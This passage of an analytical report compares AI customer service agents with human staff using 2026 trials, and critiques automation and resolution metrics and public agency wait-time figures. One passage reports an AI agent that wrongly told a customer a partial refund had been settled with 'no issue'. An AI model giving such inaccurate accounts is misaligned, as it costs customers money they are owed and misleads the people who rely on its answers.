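*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports an experiment on 20 websites that already had staffed chat. From May to September 2026, the sites randomly offered visitors a chat with either their own sales staff or Javo, an AI sales agent that told visitors it was an AI. Among people who started a chat, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead with Javo and 11.20% with staff. Satisfaction was 4.42 out of five with Javo and 4.43 with staff, and a conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person. Returns and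 cancellations were no higher with Javo than on pages with no sales agent, so there is no sign that it pushed people into purchases they regretted.

These results need independent confirmation. Tannenbaum runs the company that operates Javo, is the only author, and states that the study had no independent statistical review or registration. Visitors started a chat 8.07% of the time with Javo and 5.80% with human staff, so the two groups of chatters may differ. The plan allowed Javo to do up to 10% worse than human staff, but the results use a 7% margin. Javo passes with either margin, but the study should have explained the change.

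Tannenbaum reports that Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no agent, and by 16.9% compared with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. These figures imply that the GPT-5.2 agent cut revenue per visitor by about 6% compared with having no agent. That looks odd, because an earlier trial that Tannenbaum cites found that an AI chatbot on a retail platform raised sales by 16.3%. Either the GPT-5.2 agent put buyers off or something went wrong in the measurement.

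Even if the results hold up, making a sale is different from solving a customer's problem. A shop is keen to help a visitor choose a sofa, but it has less reason to help a customer dispute a $40 charge, because that customer is asking for the company's money.

### New AI agents against older bots

T-Tech's more recent trial had a stricter check on mistakes but a weaker comparison group. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an AI agent that answers questions about the company's referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. T-Tech randomly assigned customers to this agent or to its existing bot, which followed 20 scripted scenarios. The trial lasted eight days and covered about 17,500 conversations in each group. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a language model from 2026.

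| Measure | Old bot | New AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Messages per conversation | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 (not significantly different) |

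Customers exchanged about half as many messages with the new agent as with the old bot, and they came back less often. Reviewers who did not know which system they were judging found fewer errors by the new agent. Most of the drop came from fewer conversations in which the system did something unrelated to the customer's needs. This happened in 17.1% of reviewed conversations with the old bot and 1.5% with the new agent. In a separate review of 722 conversations with the new agent, 0.7% contained a critical error.

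The trial doesn't measure how human clerks would have done, since customers in both groups reached a bot first. The new agent also can't make changes to accounts. If a customer's bonus never arrived, it can find the rule and explain the delay, but someone else has to pay her. The gap in repeat contact narrowed from 5.2 points after two days to 2.9 after five, so some customers who seemed to have their answer came back later.

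After the launch, reviewers found errors in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations, and weekly satisfaction stayed at about 4.1, below the 4.38 in the trial. Stoianov and colleagues warn that the mix of customers and reviewed conversations may have changed. The figures therefore don't prove a decline, but they are a reason to keep measuring after a trial ends.

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, ran similar tests on five kinds of request. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares new agents, some built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, with earlier automated versions. It measures satisfaction by net promoter score, roughly the share of customers who would warmly recommend the service minus the share who would not. The self-service rate is the share of requests settled without a human agent.

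| Request | Self-service rate against the earlier version | Satisfaction against the earlier version | Satisfaction against human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | +4.8 points | +38.3 points | −1.1 points |
| Product explanations | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |
| Credit limit | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Overdue debt | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |

The first version of the card delivery agent could only search help articles or transfer the customer. Later versions could track the card and order a replacement, and had other improvements. Much of the gain probably came from letting the agent take these actions, but Gupta and colleagues did not measure that effect separately.

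The last column does not come from a randomised comparison. Nubank's staff received the requests that the AI could not settle, so they probably faced harder problems and still scored higher. If so, the gap would be wider if both had handled the same requests. But some customers may have rated staff generously out of relief at reaching a person. A company can also change the gap without improving its service, since sending frustrated customers to staff raises the AI's score.

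*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a smaller trial, run in March 2026 with about 1,300 users in each group. The new assistant offered to connect users to a person in 2.49% of its replies, down from 9.56%, which raises the worry that it might keep customers from reaching staff. But the rate of actual transfers fell only slightly, from 8.56% to 8.20%, and the researchers take this as evidence that the assistant wasn't holding back people who needed help.

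That is reasonable, but if the transfer rate counts users, the group is too small to rule out a fall of about two points. The transfer rate also doesn't measure how hard people had to push, since someone who asks three times before getting a person counts the same as someone who is offered one straight away. The share of users who solved their own problem rose by 5.1 points, which was within the margin of error.

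These trials are mostly good news for customers who already have to go through a bot to reach a company's staff, since they can expect a better bot. The trials are much less informative for customers whose company is about to replace a clerk with a bot.

### When the AI advises the staff

Some companies use AI to help customer service staff instead of replacing them. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied another randomised trial at Alibaba, of an assistant the company developed in 2023. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested a solution, which staff could use, edit or ignore. Workers with access finished chats sooner and got higher ratings, but customers came back about the same problem within three days as often as before.

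When the fifth of staff with the highest earlier ratings used the assistant, their ratings fell and repeat contact rose. They also spent longer away from each chat, perhaps because the assistant interrupted a routine that already worked.

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard ran a year-long experiment with 138 customer service workers and more than 250,000 conversations. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, workers who received AI-suggested replies answered 22% faster and sent messages that scored higher for empathy. New workers gained the most, and a complete beginner's response time fell by an estimated 70.3%. The journal's reference number for the paper dates from 2022, so the AI probably predates ChatGPT.

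AI suggestions barely improved the mood of customers who were complaining again about the same problem, such as repeated delivery failures. Workers could describe the problem more kindly, but they still couldn't fix the deliveries.

When a bot had failed and a worker then replied very quickly, customers suspected that they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies took more of these customers' time but improved their mood.

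### If ratings fall and repeat contact holds, are customers worse off?

In the Alibaba trial, customers in the AI's chats spent less time and came back about as often, yet they rated the service 0.4 points lower. In the customer cost formula, T probably fell, and nobody measured L. A rating enters only through v, the cost of a minute, which is higher when the minute is unpleasant.

The time saving is fairly secure. The average Taobao chat lasted 462 seconds, so a chat that was 15.5% shorter saved about 72 seconds. If repeat contact really did rise by 2.3 percentage points, each extra return would have to take the customer about 52 minutes to cancel the saving, or 23 minutes at the top of the margin of error. But at 25 cents a minute, 72 seconds is worth only 30 cents, so a little unpleasantness or lost money would outweigh it.

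The researchers attribute the lower ratings to how the AI communicates, because in the chats it finished alone, ratings fell by 0.858 while repeat contact did not change. Two other trials fit this explanation. In the other Alibaba trial, an AI that helped people write better messages raised ratings without changing repeat contact. In T-Tech's first trial, staff accepted 87% of the clicks that the system suggested but only 51% of its messages, and they often rewrote acceptable messages to be softer or more polite.

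If the AI's manner is the whole explanation, the harm to customers is limited. Across all the AI's chats, a minute with it would have to be 18% more unpleasant than a minute with a person for customers to be worse off overall. In the chats the AI finished alone, which took about half as long, a minute would have to be almost twice as unpleasant. Some customers may dislike bots that much, but most people in the opinion surveys preferred a machine to a long wait.

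Making the AI write more like staff may not improve the service. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version to match templates of human answers, and an AI judge rated its style higher. With real customers, that version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human agent, compared with 84.4% for the version T-Tech chose.

Customers may also have been reacting to the belief that a bot was answering, regardless of what the messages said. The suspicious customers in the Harvard experiment reacted this way even though a person was typing. In a 2019 experiment that Tannenbaum cites, a sales bot did as well as skilled staff, but purchases fell by more than 79.7% when the company told people it was a bot. Javo, which announced that it was an AI in 2026, got almost the same satisfaction score as staff. People may have grown used to AI, or they may mind it less when shopping than when complaining.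 If dislike of bots explains much of the Alibaba result, the gap in ratings should shrink over time.

Another possibility is that fewer satisfied customers rated the AI. Customers rated only 17% of all the chats. Suppose that, out of 100 customers served by a person, 12 happy ones give five stars and 5 unhappy ones give one star, for an average of 3.8. If an AI serves the same customers and four of the happy ones don't leave a rating, the average drops to 3.5, even though the customers are just as satisfied.

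The researchers checked that the two groups of workers received ratings at similar rates, but the AI's category was so small a part of the total that a change within it would hardly have shown. In T-Tech's second trial, the share of customers who answered the satisfaction survey did fall with the new agent, from 10.1% to 8.8%.

The most worrying explanation for a company is that ratings reflected losses that repeat contact did not. A customer who believes a wrong refusal doesn't contact the company again. The appendix to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* includes an example of how this could happen. A customer who had paid 653 (presumably yuan) received a refund of 598 and asked why. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The customer persisted, and a worker found that a service fee was still owed and refunded it. If the customer had accepted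 the AI's answer, the company would have kept the 55, repeat contact would have stayed at zero, and the chat would have looked short and efficient.

Where the AI handled a case alone, it saved roughly 3.7 minutes, worth about 92 cents. If only an additional 2.3% of customers gave up on a $40 claim they should have won, the average loss per customer would cancel out that saving.

This probably didn't happen on a large scale, for two reasons. The AI and the staff followed the same written procedures, so the AI had little room to refuse what a worker would have granted. Also, 73% of the chats the AI finished alone were about payment, and only 3% were about after-sales matters, which include returns and refunds. An AI that handled mainly refund disputes could do much more damage without any sign in the repeat contacts.

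Repeat contact can also indicate bad service, since it rose as ratings fell among frustrated Taobao customers and among customers served by the best workers in the other Alibaba trial. Its near-stability elsewhere is therefore some evidence that service did not get much worse there.

Most customers whose chats the AI finished were probably no worse off in time or money, but liked the experience less. The frustrated customers, about one in twelve of those the AI served, were worse off by every measure. Ratings fell almost as much in the first group (0.858) as in the second (0.928), so a manager who saw only the ratings could not tell which customers had saved half their time and which had wasted time.

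No published trial appears to compare a 2026 AI agent, working alone, with human staff on how many customers got what they were owed. Alibaba has the records to make this comparison, but it would need to check a sample of closed chats from both groups against its refund rules, including the chats of customers who never came back.

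## What common service measures count and leave out

Few companies review closed conversations to check whether customers got what they were owed. Most judge their service by five measures that their phone and chat systems produce at little extra cost.

| Measure | What it is | Whose cost it records | How it can improve while customers do worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | Share of conversations closed without a human worker | The company's | Customers give up or can't find a way to reach a person |
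| Average handling time | Staff minutes per contact | The company's | Staff hurry callers or pass them on |
| First-contact resolution | Share of problems solved in one contact | Partly the customer's, since each return takes her time | Customers with unsolved problems stop trying |
| Cost per resolution | Service spending divided by problems counted as solved | The company's | The count includes unsolved problems |
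| Satisfaction score | Share or average of survey answers | Nobody's; it records opinion | Unhappy customers leave before the survey |

Average handling time is M, the staff minutes in the two cost formulas. The automation rate measures how often M is zero, and cost per resolution covers most of K. None of the five measures includes T, the customer's own minutes, or L, the money the customer loses.

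A company can raise its automation rate by improving its AI agent or by hiding its phone number, and the rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Small (2026) warns in *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots* that companies that measure success by how many customers they deflect end up trapping them in loops.

Average handling time is just as ambiguous, because it can fall when staff are better trained or when they cut callers off. *Definitions for metrics used in the performance report* (2026), from the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, defines it to include the time an adviser spends talking, keeping the caller on hold and writing notes afterwards. The measure leaves out time in the queue, so a caller who waits 40 minutes for a six-minute answer adds only the six minutes and the time spent on notes.

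A longer average call handling time can also be a good sign. HMRC's average rose from 11 minutes 24 seconds in 2019-20 to 16 minutes 51 seconds in April to July 2026 (HMRC, 2026, for the later figure). The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) examined the earlier part of the rise. One likely cause was that simple questions had moved online, leaving advisers with the hard ones. But staff may also have become less efficient, or callers may have raised more issues once they finally got through.

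Handling time also doesn't show whether a call was necessary. HMRC classed 72% of its calls in 2023-24 as "failure demand", which covers its own errors and delays, people chasing progress, and customers' mistakes. A two-minute call from someone chasing a reply to a letter lowers the average, but a prompt reply would have spared them the call and the wait.

First-contact resolution comes closest to measuring what customers want, but organisations often measure it by asking them on the day they make contact, before a promised refund could arrive. HMRC's version, "once and done", is the share of survey respondents who say they achieved what they needed to that day. Between April and July 2026, 87% of those who had used a digital service said they had, compared with 62% of those who had phoned.

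HMRC's overall satisfaction score shows how an average can hide one group's dissatisfaction. The score was 78.0% in months when 80.9% of digital users but only 57.3% of callers were satisfied, which implies that only about one in eight responses came from callers. In 2023-24, 43.5% of callers were satisfied and the overall score was 78.7%. Caller satisfaction then rose sharply, but the overall score fell because digital users became slightly less satisfied.

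### How vendors count a resolution

Automation rates and costs per resolution depend on what counts as solved. The definitions are easiest to find at software companies that charge by the resolution, since their clients want to know what they are paying for. Fin, formerly Intercom, sells an AI agent of the same name. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company charges $0.99 for each resolution in chat or email. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer says something like "ok thanks" after the agent's last answer, and "assumed" if they leave without asking for more help.

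| What the customer does | Does Fin count a resolution? |
|---|---|
| Thanks the agent for its answer | Yes, confirmed |
| Gets an answer and leaves in silence | Yes, assumed |
| Gets an answer, is frustrated and leaves | Yes, assumed, unless the agent detects the frustration and hands her over |
| Leaves after the agent asks her a question | No |
| Asks for a person and reaches one | No |
| Asks for a person, then goes quiet when the agent requests more details | Yes, if the company has turned on the setting that collects them |
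| Comes back later to the same conversation for more help | No, Fin deducts the charge |

When a customer falls silent after an answer, the case counts as solved. It can also count as solved when a customer asks for a person but gives up on the form they have to fill in first. If a customer phones the company the next day instead of reopening the chat, the case presumably stays in the count too, since the deduction covers only a return to the same conversation. Fin also charges $0.99 when the agent follows a company's procedure that ends in a handoff, but it classes this as a separate kind of "outcome" and leaves it out of the resolution rate.

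Zendesk adds a check by a second AI. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a conversation with the standard chat agent counts as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation finds the agent's response relevant. In the advanced version, a language model reads the conversation to judge whether the agent satisfied the request, by default two hours after the customer's first message. This should catch many answers that didn't address the request. But the model has only the text, so it can't tell whether a promised refund arrived. It also would have missed the service fee that Taobao's AI overlooked if that customer had accepted the first reply.

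For some automatic email replies, Zendesk counts a resolution without such a check if neither the customer nor staff reply within 72 hours. Under that rule, the case of a customer still waiting for a person to write back would count as resolved after 72 hours, so slow staff replies would raise the automation rate.

Counting silence as a resolution makes some sense, because many satisfied customers close the window without saying thank you. A rate that included only confirmed resolutions would be far too low. But charging by the resolution gives the vendor a small reason to make the agent answer instead of asking a clarifying question, because the vendor is paid when a customer goes silent after an answer but not after a question.

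The size of the error depends on what silent customers do next. Fin advertises an average resolution rate of 76%. Suppose that, in 100 conversations, 26 customers confirm that the agent solved their problem and 50 leave without saying whether it did, and that 20 of those 50 then phone. Counting both groups as resolved gives 76%, but the real rate is 56%. In the earlier example, the agent takes 3 minutes, a person takes 12, and reaching that person after the agent fails takes 10 more, so the agent has to solve about 59% of problems to save customers time. Customers would save an average of 3.7 minutes each at a 76% rate but lose about 40 seconds at 56%.

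### Cost per resolution, now and in 2030

The same 20 callers can also make the company's cost per resolution look too low. If a call costs $5.00, the company pays $75 for the 76 resolutions, $120 for the 24 conversations that the agent passed to staff, and $100 for the later calls, a total of $295. A system that treats each later call as a new problem will record 120 resolutions at $2.46 each, but the company solved only 100 problems, at $2.95 each. The AI agent still saves money compared with $5.00 a call, but less than the recorded cost suggests, and customers are slightly worse off than if they had all phoned at the start.

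Even if a low cost per resolution is correct now, it may rise. Gartner (2026) forecast in January that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution, more than many offshore workers who serve consumers cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI vendors to stop subsidising growth and seek profit, and companies to give AI more complex problems that need more computing and expensive specialists. Its analyst Patrick Quinlan says full automation "will be prohibitively expensive for most organizations".

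Gartner's announcement gives reasons for this forecast but no calculation. Fin's list price of $0.99 would have to rise by about 32% a year for four years to reach $3. Competition between vendors pushes prices down, and Tannenbaum put the cost of a Javo sales conversation at only $0.06. The prediction about harder problems is more persuasive, but it would be a good reason for costs to rise, because paying $3 for an agent to settle a disputed bill may be better for everyone than paying $0.99 for one to give opening hours.

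If Gartner is right, a company that adopted AI only because it was cheaper would have no reason to keep it. Suppose an AI resolution costs $3.00 and an offshore worker's costs $2.50, but the AI spares the customer a nine-minute wait, which is worth $2.25 to her. Switching back to offshore workers would save the company 50 cents and cost the customer $2.25. A manager who looks only at cost per resolution would either switch back or cut the AI's cost by using a cheaper model and giving it less authority to act. Judging by cost alone can therefore lead a company to drop AI that serves customers well or keep AI that serves them badly.

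Gartner also expects rules on access to a person to raise staffed service volume by 30% by 2028, because customers would ask for a human by default. That seems high for California, whose act lets companies offer an appointment instead.

### Time on hold to two public agencies

Companies rarely publish how long their customers wait. Some public agencies do, partly because taxpayers and pensioners can't switch to a competitor. The National Audit Office calculated that callers to HMRC spent 7.0 million hours waiting to speak to an adviser in 2022-23, while advisers spent 4.7 million hours handling calls. Since 2019-20, advisers' hours had fallen by 0.3 million and callers' waiting had risen by 3.8 million. More people were paying income tax by then, so not all of the extra waiting came from shifting work onto callers. At £15 an hour, the waiting was worth about £105 million, or 12% of what HMRC's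 customer service directorate cost that year, but the department's accounts did not include it.

HMRC's published average wait, 16 minutes 24 seconds in 2022-23, understated how long callers waited because it covered only calls that an adviser answered. Adding the time people spent on calls they abandoned raises the figure to 20 minutes 28 seconds per answered call. HMRC also starts timing only after the automated messages, which took about three minutes a call in the winter of 2023-24. The average excludes callers whom HMRC cut off after they had waited 70 minutes, which happened to 43,690 people in 11 months of that year.

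HMRC could also improve its phone figures by answering fewer kinds of call. When it closed or restricted four helplines in 2023-24, it expected its reported performance to rise because fewer people would try to get through. About a third of calls that year ended after a recorded message that pointed the caller elsewhere, usually online. Only 28% of callers who heard such a message were satisfied, and HMRC did not know how many solved their problem.

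Waits have since fallen a long way.

| Period | Average wait for an answered call |
|---|---|
| 2018-19 | About 5 minutes |
| 2022-23 | 16 min 24 s |
| 2023-24 | 23 min 14 s |
| 2024-25 | 18 min 38 s |
| 2025-26 | 12 min 35 s |
| April–July 2026 | 11 min 5 s |

The figure for 2023-24 comes from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2026), and those for the next two years come from *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. In 2025-26 HMRC also met its target of answering 85% of callers who asked for an adviser, for the first time since 2017-18, but it has no target for how long those callers wait.

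The total time callers spent waiting also fell substantially. Callers who got through waited about 5.6 million hours in 2022-23, compared with a rate of 3.1 million hours a year between April and July 2026, though those months exclude the January rush to file tax returns. But 46% of callers who got through still waited more than ten minutes, and the average doesn't show differences between helplines. The minister's table shows that the wait on the employers' line rose from 22 to 27 minutes between 2023-24 and the first eight months of 2025-26, while the wait on the self-assessment line more than halved.

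Which figure HMRC chooses still matters a good deal. From April to July 2026 it "handled" 92% of all calls, but that includes the third of callers who only heard a recorded message. Advisers answered 60% of calls. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) puts HMRC's efficiency target at about 15% of planned spending by 2028-29, the largest share of any department, so HMRC will be under pressure to rely more on recordings and websites.

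The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, lets callers who face more than five minutes on hold hang up and be called back when their turn comes. Its headline figure, the average speed of answer, counts the wait for a callback as zero. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General that Senator Elizabeth Warren requested, found that 23.8 million people took a callback in the fiscal year ending September 2025 and waited 108.6 minutes for it on average. Another 9.3 million stayed on the line. The table uses these figures to count the wait in four ways.

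| Way of counting the wait, fiscal 2025 | Average |
|---|---|
| As published, with callbacks as zero | 15 minutes |
| Only people who stayed on the line | At most about 53 minutes |
| Everyone, with callback waits in full | About 93 minutes |
| Everyone, with a callback minute worth a tenth of a minute on hold | About 23 minutes |

The last row is probably the fairest, although the one-tenth weight is a guess. As with California's appointments, people can do other things until the call comes, but the agency cancels any callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day. None of the rows includes the roughly 25 million calls that ended without service.

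The audit found that the published figures were accurate and that the service had improved. The cause of the improvement is less clear. The agency's summary said it had answered 65% more calls than the year before (Social Security Administration, 2025), but the auditors' 65% counts callers served by either staff or automation, and automated calls rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million. Subtracting the automated calls leaves roughly 37 million people served by staff in fiscal 2024 and 33 million in 2025, though the comparison is rough because the auditors did not check the 2024 data. Many of the automated calls probably gave people what they wanted without a wait. But the agency's post-call survey, in which 87% said it had resolved their issue on the first contact, went only to people who had spoken to an employee, so it doesn't cover the half of callers whom automation served.

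The agency also changed what it published. In the spring of 2025 its website showed live waiting times for calls and callbacks. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) reports that these figures disappeared on 6 June and were still missing when the page returned on 16 June, though the auditors date their removal to July. According to the Star Tribune's *Social Security stops reporting call wait times and other metrics*, the new page showed the calls handled by automation, the average speed of answer and the number of customers served. The commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that the reason was that the agency did not want to discourage people from calling (Nextgov, *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*, 2025). A two-hour figure might well put off someone who would have accepted a callback, but live waiting times also let people save time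 by calling at a quieter hour.

In October 2026 the Social Security Administration announced an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, with automation handling 40% of calls and no busy signals in the last six months (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026)). The service has almost certainly become faster even when callbacks are included, since the average callback wait fell from 152 minutes in January 2025 to 62 minutes in September 2025. But if the agency still counts callbacks as zero minutes of waiting, the 5.6-minute average is well below the time most callers wait to talk to someone.

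### The case for the usual measures

Despite these weaknesses, the five measures are useful to managers because phone and chat systems record most of them automatically, so a company can see them every day. If an AI agent's automation rate jumps from 60% to 90% overnight, its handoff to human staff has probably broken, and the manager can fix it that afternoon. Checking whether refunds arrived would mean waiting for the next month's bill.

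Handling time also helps planners schedule enough staff to keep queues short. HMRC's advisers answered 1.49 million calls in July 2026 at an average of 16 minutes 28 seconds each, or about 409,000 hours of work. Measures defined the same way each year can also be compared over time, which is how auditors could show that HMRC's callers waited four times as long in 2023-24 as in 2018-19.

The automation rate is much more useful when a company also checks whether customers come back. T-Tech tracked repeat contact separately in its trial, so its higher automation rate could not simply reflect people giving up on the chat and trying again later. For some services, HMRC has "digital containment" indicators, which show whether people who used a website then phoned. These clearly improve on counting visits, but HMRC still can't tell whether people who didn't phone had solved their problems.

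Companies that buy AI agents can run a similar check on data their vendors already supply. Intercom's *Fin AI Agent report* lists confirmed and assumed resolutions as separate rates, and Zendesk (2026) added a table in May showing which tickets it counted as resolved. A company could take 200 silent customers from these records and look up how many phoned within a week. If 5% did, the vendor's rate is roughly accurate. If 40% did, as in the example above, the company is paying $0.99 each for problems its own staff then have to solve.

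## Measures that separate better service from cheaper service

Checking whether silent customers phoned again corrects only the resolution rate. To judge whether an automated service is better for its users, a company also needs to know how much time they spent, whether they got what the company owed them, and whether they would have chosen the automated service. The eight proposed measures in the table cover these questions, but no company or regulator seems to use all of them yet.

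| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Total customer minutes | Every minute from the first attempt until the customer solves the problem or stops trying, on all channels, divided by the number of customers who tried |
| Confirmed resolution | Share of customers who tried whose problem turns out to be solved in a check at least seven days later |
| Repeat contact | Share who come back about the same problem, on any channel, in the same period |
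| Outcome of those who gave up | Among customers who stopped without a confirmed resolution, the share who had a valid claim |
| Money lost | Refunds the company owed but didn't pay, plus what customers spent because of wrong answers, divided by customers who tried |
| Wait for a person | Minutes from the first request for a person to that person's first reply |
| Free-choice share | Share choosing the AI when a person is just as easy to reach and just as quick |
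| Price pass-through | Price cut times units sold, divided by the company's saving |

Three of these measures are terms in the customer cost formula: total customer minutes (T), money lost (L) and the price cut (ΔP). The other five help explain a bad result or show when a good one is misleading.

Customer minutes are hard to collect because phone, chat and email systems often keep separate logs. Spain's new customer service law (BOE, 2025) could partly solve this, because it requires companies to give each complaint a reference key or have some other way to identify the customer and her case. If they attach the same key to her chat, call and email, they can add up the minutes. Time spent queuing should count in full. Time spent waiting for a callback should count for much less, perhaps a tenth, the weight used earlier for callers to the US Social Security Administration.

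Confirming a resolution takes at least seven days, and a disputed charge on a monthly bill has to wait for the next bill. Someone then has to check the account, because a customer who says nothing may have given up. The Spanish law bans satisfaction surveys before the company has resolved the case, and it bans closing a case just because the deadline has passed. But an incomplete complaint counts as resolved if the customer doesn't complete it within the time allowed, which must be at least ten working days. A company could therefore improve its record by asking for a document that most people can't find.

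The fourth measure covers customers who gave up. A reviewer takes a random sample of their cases and checks each one against the company's written rules and the law to see whether the customer was owed anything. This can separate hassle that blocks honest customers from hassle that deters fraud, even though the two look the same in the company's accounts.

Money lost includes what customers spent because of a wrong answer, such as the price of the full-fare tickets in the Air Canada case. Mistakes in a customer's favour belong in the company's costs, because including them in the same total would hide wrong refusals to other customers.

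The best figures to publish on the wait for a person are the median, the time that the slowest 5% exceed, and the share of customers who never got through. A vaguer standard can be read in more than one way. The Spanish rule, for example, requires companies to meet 95% of requests for a person within three minutes "on average". That could mean that only five customers in a hundred may wait longer than three minutes. It could also mean that the quickest 95 must wait less than three minutes on average, which would allow 50 of them to get through at once and the other 45 to wait six minutes.

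Measuring the free-choice share requires staff who answer within seconds, at least during the test. A company can learn more by randomly offering some customers a person immediately and others a person in five or ten minutes. The share who choose the AI at each wait shows how long customers would wait to avoid it.

A company can't tell from its own prices alone how much of its savings from automation it passes on to customers, because those prices also move with wages, rents and competition. It needs to compare them with prices in places that did not automate at the same time, as in the Dutch and Oregon fuel studies.

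The same measures work for self-checkout with small changes. The shopper's time runs from when she joins a queue or reaches a machine until she leaves the shop. A correct receipt counts as a confirmed resolution, and money lost comes mostly from double scans and wrong prices. The wait for a person runs from when the machine signals for help until someone arrives.

### Two bots with the same automation rate

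Suppose 1,000 customers each have a billing problem, and a minute of their time is worth 40 cents. If staff handle every problem, each customer spends 20 minutes and each contact costs the company $6.

The company is considering two bots. Each costs 50 cents a customer, closes 800 of the 1,000 conversations and hands the other 200 to staff, so each has an automation rate of 80%.

Bot A takes 4 minutes. Of the 800 customers whose conversations it closes, 40 come back and spend another 20 minutes with staff. The 200 customers it hands over spend another 15 minutes each.

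Bot B takes 10 minutes per customer. The 200 customers it hands over to staff each spend another 25 minutes. Of the 800 it doesn't hand over, 250 come back and also spend another 25 minutes each with staff, and 150 give up on a $40 refund that the company owed them.

| Per 1,000 customers | Staff only | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact, minutes | 20,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Return visits, minutes | 0 | 40 × 20 = 800 | 250 × 25 = 6,250 |
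| After a handoff, minutes | 0 | 200 × 15 = 3,000 | 200 × 25 = 5,000 |
| All customer minutes | 20,000 | 7,800 | 21,250 |
| Value at 40 cents a minute | $8,000 | $3,120 | $8,500 |
| Lost refunds | $0 | $0 | 150 × $40 = $6,000 |
| **Cost per customer, to customers** | **$8.00** | **$3.12** | **$14.50** |
| Bots | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Staff contacts at $6 | $6,000 | 240 × $6 = $1,440 | 450 × $6 = $2,700 |
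| **Cost per customer, to the company** | **$6.00** | **$1.94** | **$3.20** |

A check after a week would show that Bot A had solved 760 of the 800 problems it closed and Bot B only 400.

Bot B lowers the total cost from $14.00 to $11.70 a customer. Adding the two bold rows gives $17.70 because that sum includes the customers' lost refunds but not the company's matching gain. The refunds come to $6.00 a customer, and the company keeps that money. Subtracting it from the company's $3.20 cost leaves the company with a gain of $2.80, and subtracting that gain from the customer's $14.50 cost gives $11.70. The total falls by $2.30 because the company is $8.80 better off with Bot B, while the average customer is $6.50 worse off.

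Bot A cuts the total to $5.06, with customers gaining $4.88 and the company $4.06. The company gains more than twice as much from Bot B, so a manager who looked only at the company's accounts would choose the bot that is worse for customers. But if each customer who leaves costs the company $300 in profit, as in the earlier example, Bot B's advantage to the company disappears once 16 more of its 1,000 customers leave.

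The averages also don't show how much Bot B's results vary between customers. The 400 customers it served properly each spent $4.00 worth of time, half as much as they would have with staff. The 450 who ended up with staff each spent $14.00 worth, and the 150 who gave up lost $44.00 each.

Bot B could be fixed without making it more capable, by letting it pay refunds and getting customers to a person faster. If it paid the 150 refunds, the average customer's cost would fall to $8.50. Cutting the time after a handoff from 25 minutes to Bot A's 15 would lower that to $7.70, which is less than with staff. The company would still spend only $3.20 on service.

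The example favors staffed service because it assumes that staff solve every problem on the first call. If a fifth of callers had to call again for 20 minutes, staffed service would cost customers $9.60 and the company $7.20. Bot A would then look even better by comparison, but Bot B would still be worse for customers than staffed service.

Real AI agents with similar automation rates can also differ in how often they harm people. Before its main trial, T-Tech tested several candidates on live customers. Two closed 82.2% and 84.4% of conversations without staff, but Stoianov and colleagues report that experts found critical errors in 3.1% of the first agent's reviewed conversations and 0.9% of the second's. Both rates were below the company's limit of 5%. If each critical error cost a customer $40, a 5% rate would mean an average loss of $2.00 per customer, equivalent to five extra minutes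 on the phone for everyone.

### How to run a fair trial

A trial should randomly assign customers to three groups: one served by staff, one served by the AI agent with a handoff to staff, and one that chooses between them. Customers should stay in their assigned group for the whole trial, whichever channel they use, so that a return visit counts against the service that failed to solve their problem.

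The staffed group has to get the service that the AI would replace. Tannenbaum handled this well in the sales trial. The human staff kept their usual tools, scripts, incentives and hours, and were compared with the AI only on visitors who arrived while the staffed chat was open. Customers who come at night need a separate comparison, because without the AI they would wait until morning. For them, an agent that solves only half of the problems may still be a big improvement.

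The queue for staff can bias a trial that compares AI with staffed service. When the AI takes some of the customers, the queue gets shorter for everyone else, including the staffed group, so the trial understates the AI's benefit. If the company cuts staff during the trial and the queue grows, the trial overstates it. The simplest remedy is to reserve enough staff for the staffed group to keep the number of callers per employee the same as before the trial.

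Alibaba randomised its workers instead of its customers, so the researchers could see the AI's effect on the workers' other chats. But returning customers could presumably reach a worker from either group, which makes it harder to compare their final outcomes. A large company could measure both by randomising whole call centres or regions.

The results must include everyone who tried to get help, including people who failed to log in, hung up in the queue or asked for a person straight away. If the company counted only the conversations that Bot B closed, at ten minutes each, the bot would look twice as fast as staff.

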